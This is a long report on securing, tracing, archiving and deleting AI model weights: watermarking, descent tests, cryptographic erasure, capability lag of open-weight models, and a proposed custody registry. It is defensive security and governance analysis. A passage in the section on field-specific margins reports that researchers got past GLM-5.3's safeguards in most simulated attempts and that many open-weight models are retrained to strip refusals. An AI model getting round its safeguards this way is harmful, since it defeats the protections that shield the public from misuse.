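Giving each recipient a different mark would help trace a leak. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) does this for models that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. When a prompt begins with a secret trigger, the marked model sends it to an unusual expert, and the choice of expert encodes one symbol of the recipient's code. Each code has 16 symbols, each with four possible values, so the owner trains 64 small adapters and merges 16 of them into each copy. This gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes without further training.

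The researchers tested five models and made 50 marked copies of each. They correctly identified up to 100% of copies with access to the weights, and at least 98.8% from outputs alone. If the watermark in Mistral's leaked model was of this kind, the company could have used it to identify which customer's copy had leaked. The method assumes that a thief lacks the resources to distil the model on a large scale. This is reasonable for a customer's careless employee, but not for the companies that US agencies accused of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026.

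Some marks show up in the text that a model writes. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) tested one such method on two models. The owner adds secret random noise to some weights, then trains the model to strengthen the signal in its text. To test a passage, the owner works out how the original weights would have to change to make it more likely, and scores how closely the direction of that change lines up with the noise. For unrelated text, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms 1% of the time. The owner needs the secret noise and the original model, but only text from the suspect model.

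With this threshold, the test detected 96.4% of 200-token passages from one of the models, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Zhao and colleagues report that the mark remained detectable to some extent after the model was compressed to 8 bits, pruned, or merged with another model. Editing the text can also hide the mark. The detection rate fell to 85.2% after light paraphrasing, 25.4% after heavier paraphrasing, and 6.8% after random deletion of half the words. Even a 25.4% rate is useful if the owner can collect more text. From 20 heavily paraphrased passages, the owner would expect about 5 detections if the marked model wrote them and 0.2 if an unrelated model did. However, the detections may not be independent, since the owner tests every passage with the same key.

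A watermark only has to survive changes that leave the model usable. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% detection at a pruning ratio of 0.1, and finds that the model's accuracy drops sharply beyond 0.3. But thieves and hobbyists usually combine several milder changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds no standard benchmark for combinations such as compression followed by fine-tuning. Watermarks also can't identify copies that left the owner's control before the owner started using them, which probably includes most old checkpoints.

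### Tests of descent

Other tests detect traces that training leaves in any model, so they work on unmarked copies too. A layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units whose order is arbitrary. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so unit 17 of a descendant still resembles unit 17 of its parent. Unit 17 has no special resemblance between two models that started training from different random numbers.

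Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They measure how similar two models are, then measure again after each of 99 random shuffles of one model's units. The probability that two unrelated models are more similar in the original order than after every shuffle is 1 in 100. A faster version can give probabilities below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing how small a probability to require.

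Tests for whether two models are related found all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens. The tests also confirmed that the leaked Mistral model descends from Llama 2, as Mistral had said. They need the weights of both models, and anyone can defeat them by shuffling the copy's units. A second version matches units by how they respond to the same inputs, so shuffling doesn't affect it. This version also separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, but it has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms.

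Thakur and Khoury get round shuffling with some simple algebra. One matrix of weights, W_in, carries signals into the hidden units, and another, W_out, carries them out. If P is the matrix that shuffles the units, a thief's copy contains P·W_in and W_out·Pᵀ. Multiplying the two gives

(W_out·Pᵀ)(P·W_in) = W_out·W_in,

because PᵀP leaves everything unchanged. The product is therefore the same before and after the shuffle. They subtract a component that all trained models of this type share, and compare what is left.

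In a test of whether two models are related, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair among 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of 30-million-parameter language models. Llama 2 was also compared with ten public models. Its chat version scored 0.995 out of 1, and CodeLlama, which had much more further training, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. A deliberate attack on the small networks lowered the score to the threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance, and reliably below it with a 12% loss, either of which some thieves would accept. The test also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, and it can't show which one is the parent.

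If a suspected copy is available only as an online service, the original model's owner can examine only its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) selected 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model confidently gave an unusual wrong answer, then checked whether the suspect made the same mistakes. They used 56 models, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs. They did not test deliberate evasion, and they acknowledge that a thief who knew where the questions came from could train the model to answer them differently.

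Results from methods that examine only a model's outputs depend heavily on test conditions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method found 80–90% of related models with 3,000 prompts per model, and that 90–95% of its positive results were correct. On the *Stemma* benchmark, the same method found only 19% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The benchmark often compared a base model given plain text with a descendant given prompts in a chat format. When both received plain text, the best of the older methods found 82% of related pairs.

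Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a wide search. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 chatbots, ten of which secretly run descendants of its model. At *Stemma*'s rates, it would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about 100, so it would need other evidence before accusing anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sensibly concludes that people can get round both watermarks and descent tests with some effort, but that both could still be useful, much like fingerprints in a criminal case.

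Descent tests may be more useful inside a company than against thieves. If a developer finds an unlabelled file of weights on an old drive, nobody has tried to disguise it, and the developer has all the likely relatives to compare it with. A test could quickly show which family of models it belongs to. Identifying the exact checkpoint is harder because all checkpoints from the same run are related. Still, the scores tend to fall as checkpoints get further apart, which might suggest a rough order. None of these methods searches for copies, so someone has to find the file first, and also decrypt it before testing.

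### What a delete command leaves behind

When someone deletes a weights file, an ordinary file system removes the file's entry from an index and marks the space as free. The weights stay on the drive until the system overwrites them, and recovery software can often read them until then.

Large storage systems add further copies. A snapshot preserves the state of a file system at one moment by keeping the old blocks of data and writing any changes elsewhere. If an engineer then overwrites a weights file with zeros, the zeros go into new blocks and the snapshot keeps the original weights. In Amazon's S3 storage service, when versioning is on, an ordinary delete command only adds a marker that hides the file, and earlier versions remain. Google Cloud's published deletion policy allows about six months for data to disappear from backups.

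Storage systems also keep replicas, which are copies on different machines that protect against hardware failure. Suppose a company stores three replicas of a model in each of two regions and keeps each monthly backup tape for a year. One line in the registry could then stand for 6 + 12 = 18 physical copies. A delete command would normally remove the six replicas but not the copies on tape.

A single file is hard to erase from a solid-state drive. To avoid wearing out any one part of the drive, its controller writes new data to fresh locations, so overwriting a file can miss the original. Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested this in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) by taking drives apart and reading the chips directly. Standard methods of overwriting a single file left between 4% and 75% of its contents. One drive reported that its built-in erase command had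 succeeded, although all the data was still there. Drives have improved since, but the experiment is a good reason to verify an erasure instead of trusting the drive's report.

### Overwriting, destroying and erasing the key

The main American guidance on erasing storage is NIST's Special Publication 800-88. The current version, Revision 2, came out in September 2025 and replaced one from 2014. NIST now leaves most instructions for particular kinds of drive to other standards, especially IEEE 2883, and concentrates on how an organisation should choose, carry out and check its methods. The EU Code of Practice doesn't define "secure deletion", so a company might reasonably adopt NIST's three levels:

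| Level | What it protects against | Typical methods | Can the drive be used again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the drive's normal connection | Overwriting all the space a user can reach | Yes |
| Purge | Recovery with advanced laboratory equipment | A drive's built-in sanitising command, cryptographic erasure | Usually |
| Destroy | Recovery with advanced laboratory equipment | Melting, incineration, disintegration | No |

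Overwriting takes time. At 250 megabytes a second, filling a 30-terabyte hard drive with zeros takes about 33 hours. Physical destruction is quicker, but the fragments have to be very small. A modern hard drive holds about 1.5 terabits per square inch, so a fragment 2 millimetres square could contain

1.5 trillion bits ÷ 645 mm² × 4 mm² ≈ 9.3 billion bits,

or about 1.2 gigabytes. For a list of passwords, that would be a disaster. It is only 0.06% of a 2-terabyte model and almost certainly useless by itself, although it could hold a small adapter or an encryption key.

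Cryptographic erasure is usually the best way to erase weights. The developer encrypts the model before storing it and later has to destroy only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Without the key, the encrypted weights are indistinguishable from random data. This is often the only method available to cloud customers, since they can't reach the physical drives. Destroying the key also makes all the encrypted copies in snapshots, replicas and old tapes unreadable at once, including any missing from the registry.

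For this method, NIST's guidance requires the system to encrypt the data before first writing it to the drive, because turning on encryption later can leave older, readable blocks behind. The encryption must be strong, and the developer must destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups or held by a third party. Each model should also have its own key, because if one key protects a whole archive, the company can't erase one model without losing the rest.

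Destroying the key has no effect on copies that someone has already decrypted. A server running the model holds usable weights in memory, and an engineer may have saved a decrypted copy for an experiment. A partner may have re-encrypted the model with its own key. The developer has to find and erase each of these copies separately.

NIST also recommends a certificate for each item an organisation sanitises, recording the item's serial number, the method used, how someone verified the result, and who did the work. Because these certificates identify drives rather than models, a company that wants to show it has erased a particular model also needs a registry linking that model to every drive that stored it and every key that encrypted it.

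### Proving that a device is empty

An inspector may not trust the person who signs the certificate. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed "proof of secure erasure", a way for a device to prove that it has erased its memory. They designed it for small embedded devices that might contain malicious software.

The inspector sends the device as much random data as it can hold, then asks for a code computed from all of it. The key for computing the code comes last, so the device can't compute the code as the data arrives and then discard the data. It has to store everything, overwriting whatever was there before.

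If the device secretly keeps *k* bits of its old contents, it has no room for *k* bits of the random data and must guess them. The chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about 1 in 10³⁰ for only 100 bits, so the device would have almost no chance of hiding a whole model. Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias showed in 2014 how to reduce the amount of data that the inspector has to send.

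The proof depends on two assumptions that are hard to guarantee in a data centre. The device must be cut off from other machines during the test, since they could help it pass. The inspector must also know exactly how much memory the device has. Solid-state drives have spare capacity that users can't see, often 7% or more. On a 30-terabyte drive, 7% is 2.1 terabytes, enough to hide a trillion-parameter model.

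Even a perfect proof of erasure applies only to the device that the inspector tested. Suppose two identical drives held the same model, and someone copied the weights from only one of them. After a complete erasure, both drives contain the same random data, so any test must give the same result for both and can't reveal whether another copy exists. An inspector would need other evidence, such as access logs, network records and interviews, all of which can be incomplete.

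### Keeping an archive readable

A company that keeps a model for decades risks silent corruption, in which a drive returns wrong data without reporting an error. Bairavasundaram and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, studied 1.53 million drives over 41 months and found more than 400,000 blocks whose contents didn't match their checksums. Over 17 months, such mismatches occurred on 0.66% of the cheaper drives and 0.06% of the more expensive ones. Rates for current drives may be quite different.

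The effect of a flipped bit on a model depends on which bit it is. For example, if the last bit flips in a weight of 0.02 stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the weight changes by about 0.6%, which nobody would notice. If the highest bit of the exponent flips instead, the weight becomes about 6.8 × 10³⁶, which would probably ruin the model's output.

Regular hash checks will detect either error, but the archive needs a second copy to repair it. If staff hash the file in pieces, they can build a good copy from the undamaged pieces of two copies, as long as the damage is in different places. A 2-terabyte model divided into 1-gigabyte pieces needs 2,000 hashes, which take up only 64 kilobytes. Staff can also hash the encrypted file, which lets them check its condition without being able to read the weights.

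Intact weights may still be unusable. If the company loses the encryption key, it has accidentally performed a cryptographic erasure. It can reduce this risk by dividing the key among several custodians. To run the model, the company also needs the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model works with, and the code that specifies how the layers fit together. The storage medium can become obsolete too. LTO-10 tape drives, which went on sale in 2025, can't read tapes from any earlier generation.

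Hardware is a subtler problem because developers often write software for one kind of chip. A company could also archive a slow, plain version of the program that would run on almost any computer. This version can be short, as with Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, which runs Llama 2 models with about 700 lines of C code. A current frontier model would need more code, but writing it would probably still be practical.

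The only convincing way to check an archive is to restore a model from it. Staff would decrypt the weights, load them on current machines, run a fixed set of prompts, and compare the results with those recorded when the model was stored. The results won't match exactly, because different chips add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The company therefore needs to record the model's probabilities for each next token and decide in advance how large a difference to accept. No developer appears to have published a test like this for a retired frontier model.

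Pixar learned the value of restoration tests in 1998, when someone accidentally deleted most of *Toy Story 2* from its servers. Staff then found that the backups had been failing for some time. They recovered the film because a technical director, who had been working from home after having a baby, had a recent copy on her own computer. For an AI developer, a copy like that would be a serious security problem. Restoration tests remove the need to rely on such a copy, but each test also puts decrypted weights on working machines, and someone has to erase them afterwards.

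## How the danger of an old model changes, and where the comparison with sources fails

A well-kept archive preserves a model's dangerous abilities. How much those abilities matter in ten years depends largely on which models other people can download by then, so the danger of stored weights changes very differently from that of a radioactive source.

### Decay and obsolescence

A source weakens at a fixed rate. If its activity is A₀ today, then after *t* years it is

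A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/T),

where T is the half-life, the time in which half the radioactive atoms decay. For caesium-137, T is about 30 years. The Goiânia source had an activity of 50.9 TBq in 1987, so in 2026 what remains of it has

50.9 × 2^(−39/30) ≈ 21 TBq,

which is still about 200 times the dangerous amount. Nothing that people do to the caesium in practice changes this rate.

Weights don't decay, so if someone restores GPT-4 in 2060, it should answer much as it did in 2023. Husom and colleagues point out that a language model can't break or wear out, and that people mostly stop using one because a better one has appeared. They cite Ana Trisovic, who tracked 62 models through 108,000 research papers and found that academics drop models sooner and sooner, mainly because of competition. *Scrapyard AI* (Böhlen and Krishna, 2026) likewise describes discarded models as technically capable products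 that are no longer an economic priority.

An old model stays as capable as ever, but the extra danger from its theft falls as freely available models improve. A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free model, and that advantage is zero once an open-weight model matches the stolen one in every respect. The theft then adds no danger, but only because everyone already has access to something equally dangerous. The thief's advantage is still the right thing for a company to estimate when deciding how heavily to guard an archive.

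### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in several ways. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and counts back to the first proprietary model on sale that scored at least as high. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the group took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

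Two other measurements concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry uses an index of cyber benchmarks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Ability | Measured by | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days, up from 64 when its weights came out |
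| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Length of task | Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | Mid-2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking benchmarks combined | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The trend is unclear. The general lag has grown slightly from Epoch's average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, but AISI's figure for hacking has shrunk from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. AISI puts less weight on its long simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

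Most of these figures probably make open-weight models look better than they should. Epoch notes that such models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that leading labs don't always release their most capable models. The unreleased models matter here because a developer's archive includes models it never sold, and outsiders can't place those on any index.

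An old model also becomes less worth stealing as similar performance gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running models at a given level of performance on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per hacking task at list prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, performed about as well on such tasks and cost $0.28. A thief wouldn't pay Anthropic's prices, but would have to find hardware to run the older model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match the frontier.

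### Estimating when a model loses its margin

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and Epoch scores it at 150.0. The first open-weight model to score higher seems to have been Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 151.6 and came out on April 20, 2026. GPT-5 therefore stayed ahead of open-weight models for 256 days, which is twice Epoch's average lag.

Much of the difference comes from the date Epoch counts from. On these scores, Kimi K2.6 would have led the field until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on November 18, 2025. Epoch's stricter method counts from that date and gives a lag of five months, but GPT-5 had been on sale for three months by then. A custodian who wants to know when a particular model will lose its lead has to count from that model's release, as Raschka does.

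Claude Fable 5.2, a current model that Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If open-weight models caught up with it in 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with Claude Fable 5.1, it would lose its margin on January 12, 2027. If they took 256 days, as they did with GPT-5, that would happen on July 23, 2027.

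The size of the gap gives another estimate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed score rose by 9.4 points in 259 days, or about 13 points a year. Epoch's average gap between closed and open-weight models was 8 points. If open-weight models improve at the same 13 points a year, they need

8 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.6 years

to reach the closed model's score, or a little over seven months, which points to June 2027. Fable 5.2 may last longer because it scored above the earlier trend. Subtracting one of the May scores from 174 would be a mistake, since Epoch changed how it calculates the index on November 4, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

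The estimate is therefore some time between January and July 2027, a wide range for a forecast of a few months. By contrast, a physicist can predict how active a caesium source will be in 2127. The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best weights. If they stopped, any stored model that still had a margin over the public ones would keep that margin.

### How an old model can gain abilities

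These estimates assume that a stored model's abilities stay as they were when it was tested. The weights don't change, but a thief can do more with them as methods improve.

Further training has the largest effect on how dangerous an old model is. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the long first phase (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). AISI had found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026.

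Researchers at Anthropic then tested the new version and found it strong at building complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Exploits are programs that use a security flaw to break into a system. Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in criticising a rival, but Epoch AI independently reached a similar result. In its test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who judged in June that the base model was safely behind would have had to revise that judgement within months.

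Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3, from July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes October's K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. Both companies had expert staff and a lot of computing power. A lone criminal with a stolen checkpoint has neither, but a rival company or a government might have both.

More computing at run time can help without any training. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study in which GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. The testers then repeated the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens, and the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Among recent models, this measure has doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth

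log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress, which is longer than any lag in the table. The result is somewhat generous, because repeating only the failures gives the model a second chance at those tasks and no chance to fail the others.

Better tools and instructions can also keep an old model useful. Husom and colleagues list document retrieval and reusable sets of instructions among the methods. In a small example, Böhlen and Krishna wanted Llama 4 to interpret satellite images recorded in 13 bands of light, but the model accepts only ordinary colour pictures. They first combined the bands with simple arithmetic, and say the model then distinguished mines from urban areas as well as much more powerful models did.

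However, most of these methods also work on models that anyone can download, so they may make a stolen model more capable without increasing the thief's advantage over people using public models. This objection is convincing for tools, prompting and run-time computing. It is weaker for further training, because the result depends on the base model, and a large company's unpublished base model might respond better than any public one. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

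### Margins in a single field, and the EU exemption

An overall score can hide a large advantage in one field. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a major advance specifically in exploit development. Open-weight developers can also limit their models in one field. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it. A closed model that scores lower overall could therefore still be more useful to a hacker than an open-weight one.

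The same could happen in biology. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which removing data on hazardous biology from the training set greatly reduced the model's knowledge of it, though another team's similar filtering was ineffective. If open-weight developers filter well, an old model trained on unfiltered data might keep its advantage for years.

A helpful-only model's willingness to answer any request probably gives it little lasting advantage, because refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A variant that a company has trained to be good at hacking, to see how bad the worst case might be, is more serious.

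Even a lead in a specialised skill can be short-lived. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that freely available models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. That looks premature, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out that month. Uren's argument was much stronger by August, when GLM-5.3 appeared.

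The EU Code's exemption for models less capable than a downloadable one works well for most old models. Epoch scores the original GPT-4 at 126.0, nearly 26 points below the downloadable Kimi K2.6, a gap equal to about two years of progress. A thief would almost certainly do better to start from Kimi than to improve GPT-4.

The exemption works badly when the two models are close. A retired model that is one point behind overall might be well ahead in hacking, or might overtake the public model after two months of further training. The scores also aren't precise enough to separate models one point apart, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A cautious company would compare the models separately in each dangerous field, allow for improvements a capable thief could make, and stop protecting the old model only when the public one is clearly ahead. It would also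 keep the old model in its registry, because it might have to find the model for a court even if no thief would want it.

### Where the comparison with sources fails

Changing danger is only one of the ways in which weights differ from sealed sources.

| | Sealed source | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| After a theft | The source is gone | The original is usually still there |
| Detection from outside | Radiation sets off detectors | They emit nothing |
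| Quantity | Nobody can multiply it | Anyone with one copy can make more |
| Recovery | Ends the danger if the capsule is intact | Doesn't affect other copies |
| Change over time | Predictable from the half-life | Depends on rival models and new methods |
| Route to harm | Can injure people who don't know what it is | Someone has to run the model, or the model has to be running already |
| Disposal | Often expensive | Cheap, but nobody can prove that no copy remains |
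| Reasons to keep it | Few, once nobody needs it | Research, users' wishes, possibly the model's own interests |

The most important check in the American tracking system, the annual reconciliation of inventory, doesn't detect the copying of weights. A hospital that reconciles its sources every January will find that a stolen one is missing, but an AI company could reconcile its weights the day after someone had copied the entire archive and find every file in place. Reconciliation can still reveal a missing file or a forgotten copy on the company's own systems. To detect copying, the company needs access logs and alarms on outgoing data that are already running when the theft begins.

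Weights also lack the final safeguard that sources have, the radiation detectors that caught the steel from Juárez and the Indonesian shoes. A drive containing a stolen model goes through customs like any other drive.

Because a single copy is enough, every extra copy adds to the risk in a way that has no equivalent for sources. Suppose a company keeps 18 copies of a model and each has an independent 1% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least one is

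1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%,

compared with 3% if the company keeps three copies. Someone with 18 identical caesium sources would face the same 17% chance of losing at least one, but a thief who took one would have an eighteenth of the material. A thief who takes one copy of the weights has the whole model. In reality the risks aren't independent, since one stolen password might open several systems, so deleting surplus copies would help less than this suggests. It would still help.

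Abandoned weights should cause far fewer accidents than abandoned radioactive sources. Carrying a hard drive home does not make anyone ill, and a scrap dealer who finds one will probably wipe it and sell it. The injuries at Goiânia and Samut Prakan are therefore a poor guide to how much harm to expect from abandoned weights. The danger from dormant weights comes mainly from people who know what they are stealing.

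A defender could accept all of this and reply that the comparison is about institutions, which lose track of things for reasons unrelated to physics. A property dispute, a lost lease and a clear-out preceded the accidents in Goiânia, Samut Prakan and Delhi respectively. Radioactivity explains why people died, but the owners would have neglected the machines in the same way if they had been harmless. AI companies also have disputes, leases and staff who leave.

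This reply is largely right, and it supports borrowing the rules on named custodians, transfers and changes of premises, but not the regulators' confidence that a loss will eventually be discovered. Physical differences also affect how institutions behave. Holders often put off disposing of sources because of the cost, but deleting a checkpoint costs almost nothing. If an AI company keeps thousands of checkpoints, the likelier explanation is that nobody has had to decide whether to delete them. A deadline for that decision might reduce the number kept, whereas a compulsory disposal fund like the EU's would do little.

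## A procedure for weights from first save to deletion

This procedure is a proposal, not a description of any company's practice. Parts of it come from published guidance, which is named at the relevant step. The rest is inferred from failures at AI companies and among holders of radioactive sources. Its intervals and thresholds are judgements that a company should adjust.

### Registering a copy at the first save

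The record should begin when training software first saves a checkpoint, because a checkpoint can go dormant without anyone deciding that it should, as happens in ByteDance's storage system. A company can enforce this simply through encryption. If its key system issues a key only for a file that already has a registry entry, nobody can save encrypted weights to shared storage without registering them. Software fills in most of the entry, so researchers have no form to complete.

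A single entry for the whole training run can cover checkpoints that stay on the training machines' internal drives, where later checkpoints soon overwrite them. Each checkpoint that reaches shared storage needs its own entry, and so does each further copy.

| What the entry records | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Model, version, training step, and the copy it came from | OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for several different models |
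| Hash of each block of weights | Nobody can identify a file with an uninformative name |
| Tokenizer, code and any larger model needed to run it | The weights survive but nobody can use them |
| Device, site and the organisation that runs it | Fireworks' customers waited up to a month to learn what intruders had reached |
| Custodian and deputy | The Juárez hospital's senior staff left, and nobody else understood the machine |
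| Which key encrypts it and who holds that key (never the key itself) | An erasure misses a spare key |
| Danger tier, with the date and the tests behind it | GLM-5.3 gained hacking ability from further training within months |
| Outside recipient, proof of receipt, and return or deletion date | An old Mistral prototype stayed with a customer, who leaked it |
| Legal orders and promises that apply | Staff delete evidence, or keep a model that a regulator ordered them to destroy |
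| Date of the next decision | US licence holders can store a disused source indefinitely and still comply with the tracking rule |

For intermediate checkpoints, that last date should be an expiry date, perhaps 90 days after the run ends. The software then deletes the checkpoint unless someone has claimed it and given a reason to keep it, or an order or promise requires keeping it.

A copy's danger tier determines how closely the company watches it. The tier depends on how much more a thief could do with the copy than with the best model anyone can download, judged separately for hacking, biology and any other dangerous field.

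| Tier | Copies it covers | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ahead of every downloadable model in at least one dangerous field, or not yet tested | Monthly |
| B | Behind in every such field, but close enough that further training might change that | Every three months |
| C | Clearly behind in every such field | Yearly |

Late checkpoints and helpful-only variants usually belong in tier A with the finished model. Staff should review the tiers about every three months, because the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Tier C copies stay in the registry, even though the EU Code drops its registry duty for a model once a more capable one can be downloaded.

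### Searching for copies that nobody registered

Automatic registration won't cover weights saved before the company introduced it, or a decrypted copy that an engineer makes for a short experiment. In RAND (2024), a study of weight security, Nevo and colleagues expect companies at the second of five security levels either to prevent untracked copies or to search their networks for them regularly. They point out that a thief can steal weights from an otherwise well-defended company if a less secure copy exists.

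Staff should start the search with cloud bills and the job logs of training clusters. They should then hash the large files on every system, look for matches, and run descent tests on any unlabelled weights.

No scan will find a drive in a cupboard or a checkpoint on a former engineer's laptop, so the company also has to ask people. Before an employee leaves, someone should go through the copies that employee made and ask about any others. The company should write to former staff with the same question. Judging by Moldova's survey for orphan radioactive sources, this could well be the most productive step for finding old weights.

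People will answer honestly only if it is safe. RAND recommends making it "very easy and blameless" for employees to report a lost device, and the IAEA's guidance protects people who promptly report an orphan source. A developer could similarly offer a few months in which anyone may declare a copy without being disciplined or sued, though it can't promise that they won't be prosecuted.

If the scan and the survey are independent, comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. Suppose the scan finds 12 unregistered copies, the survey finds 10, and 6 copies appear in both. The survey caught half of the scan's 12, so its 10 finds are probably about half of the total:

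10 ÷ (6 ÷ 12) = 20 copies.

Together the searches found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different copies, which leaves about four that neither search found. The real number would be higher if some copies were hard to find by either method, such as a copy that someone deliberately took home.

### Custody, transfers and copy alerts

Every entry needs one named custodian and a deputy. A team is a poor custodian because each member can assume that someone else is checking. The custodian shouldn't lead the project that produced the weights. The EU Code similarly bars senior managers who support and monitor a signatory's risk management from running the business that creates the risk. When a custodian leaves, the company should complete the departure only after someone else has accepted each of that person's entries.

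RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists the basic protections, including encryption, restricted access, and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. The third level in the 2024 study goes further by keeping weights in a few centrally managed places and preventing researchers from freely copying them.

Before sending weights to a partner, the custodian should confirm the request with the receiving organisation, using contact details that did not come from the request. GAO's forged licences failed only when a seller called the regulator. The recipient then names its own custodian, agrees a date for return or deletion, and sends back the hash of the weights it received. If the hash is late or wrong, someone investigates that day. An evaluator can often work on the developer's machines instead, which avoids creating another copy.

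Reconciliation has to check registry entries against storage to find missing copies, and storage against the registry to find unrecorded ones. Someone other than the custodian should do it, because a careless custodian could confirm the entries without looking. The company should also reconcile before a lease ends, before it sells servers or merges with another firm, and before any large clear-out, since several of the source accidents followed events like these.

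Since reconciliation can't detect copying, the company also needs alerts on outgoing data. In one arrangement that RAND describes, researchers can run any code they like on the weights inside a closed environment, but each can take out only 1 gigabyte a month, and no more than 50 accounts have this allowance. A trillion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up 500 gigabytes, so one dishonest researcher would need

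500 GB ÷ 1 GB a month = 500 months,

or nearly 42 years. All 50 accounts together would need only ten months, so an intruder who controlled many accounts could still succeed. The company therefore needs a second alarm on the total. The study also warns that a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous abilities, which would cut the ten months to two and a half.

### Splitting the key

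A single key holder could leak an encrypted model, or destroy it by losing the key. Dividing the key among several people helps only if the company can still decrypt the model after one part of the key is lost.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election because a trustee lost his part of the key needed to decrypt the votes, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held one part, and decryption required all three. The association has since decided to require only two of the three parts, NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election* reports. It also promised clearer written procedures for trustees, Turner reported.

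The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people hold shares and any three can recover the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company chooses two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses all three to define a curve:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The key is the curve's value at x = 0. Each holder receives one other point:

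f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51, f(5) = 72.

Only one curve of this type passes through any three given points. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can find its value at zero by calculating

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7,

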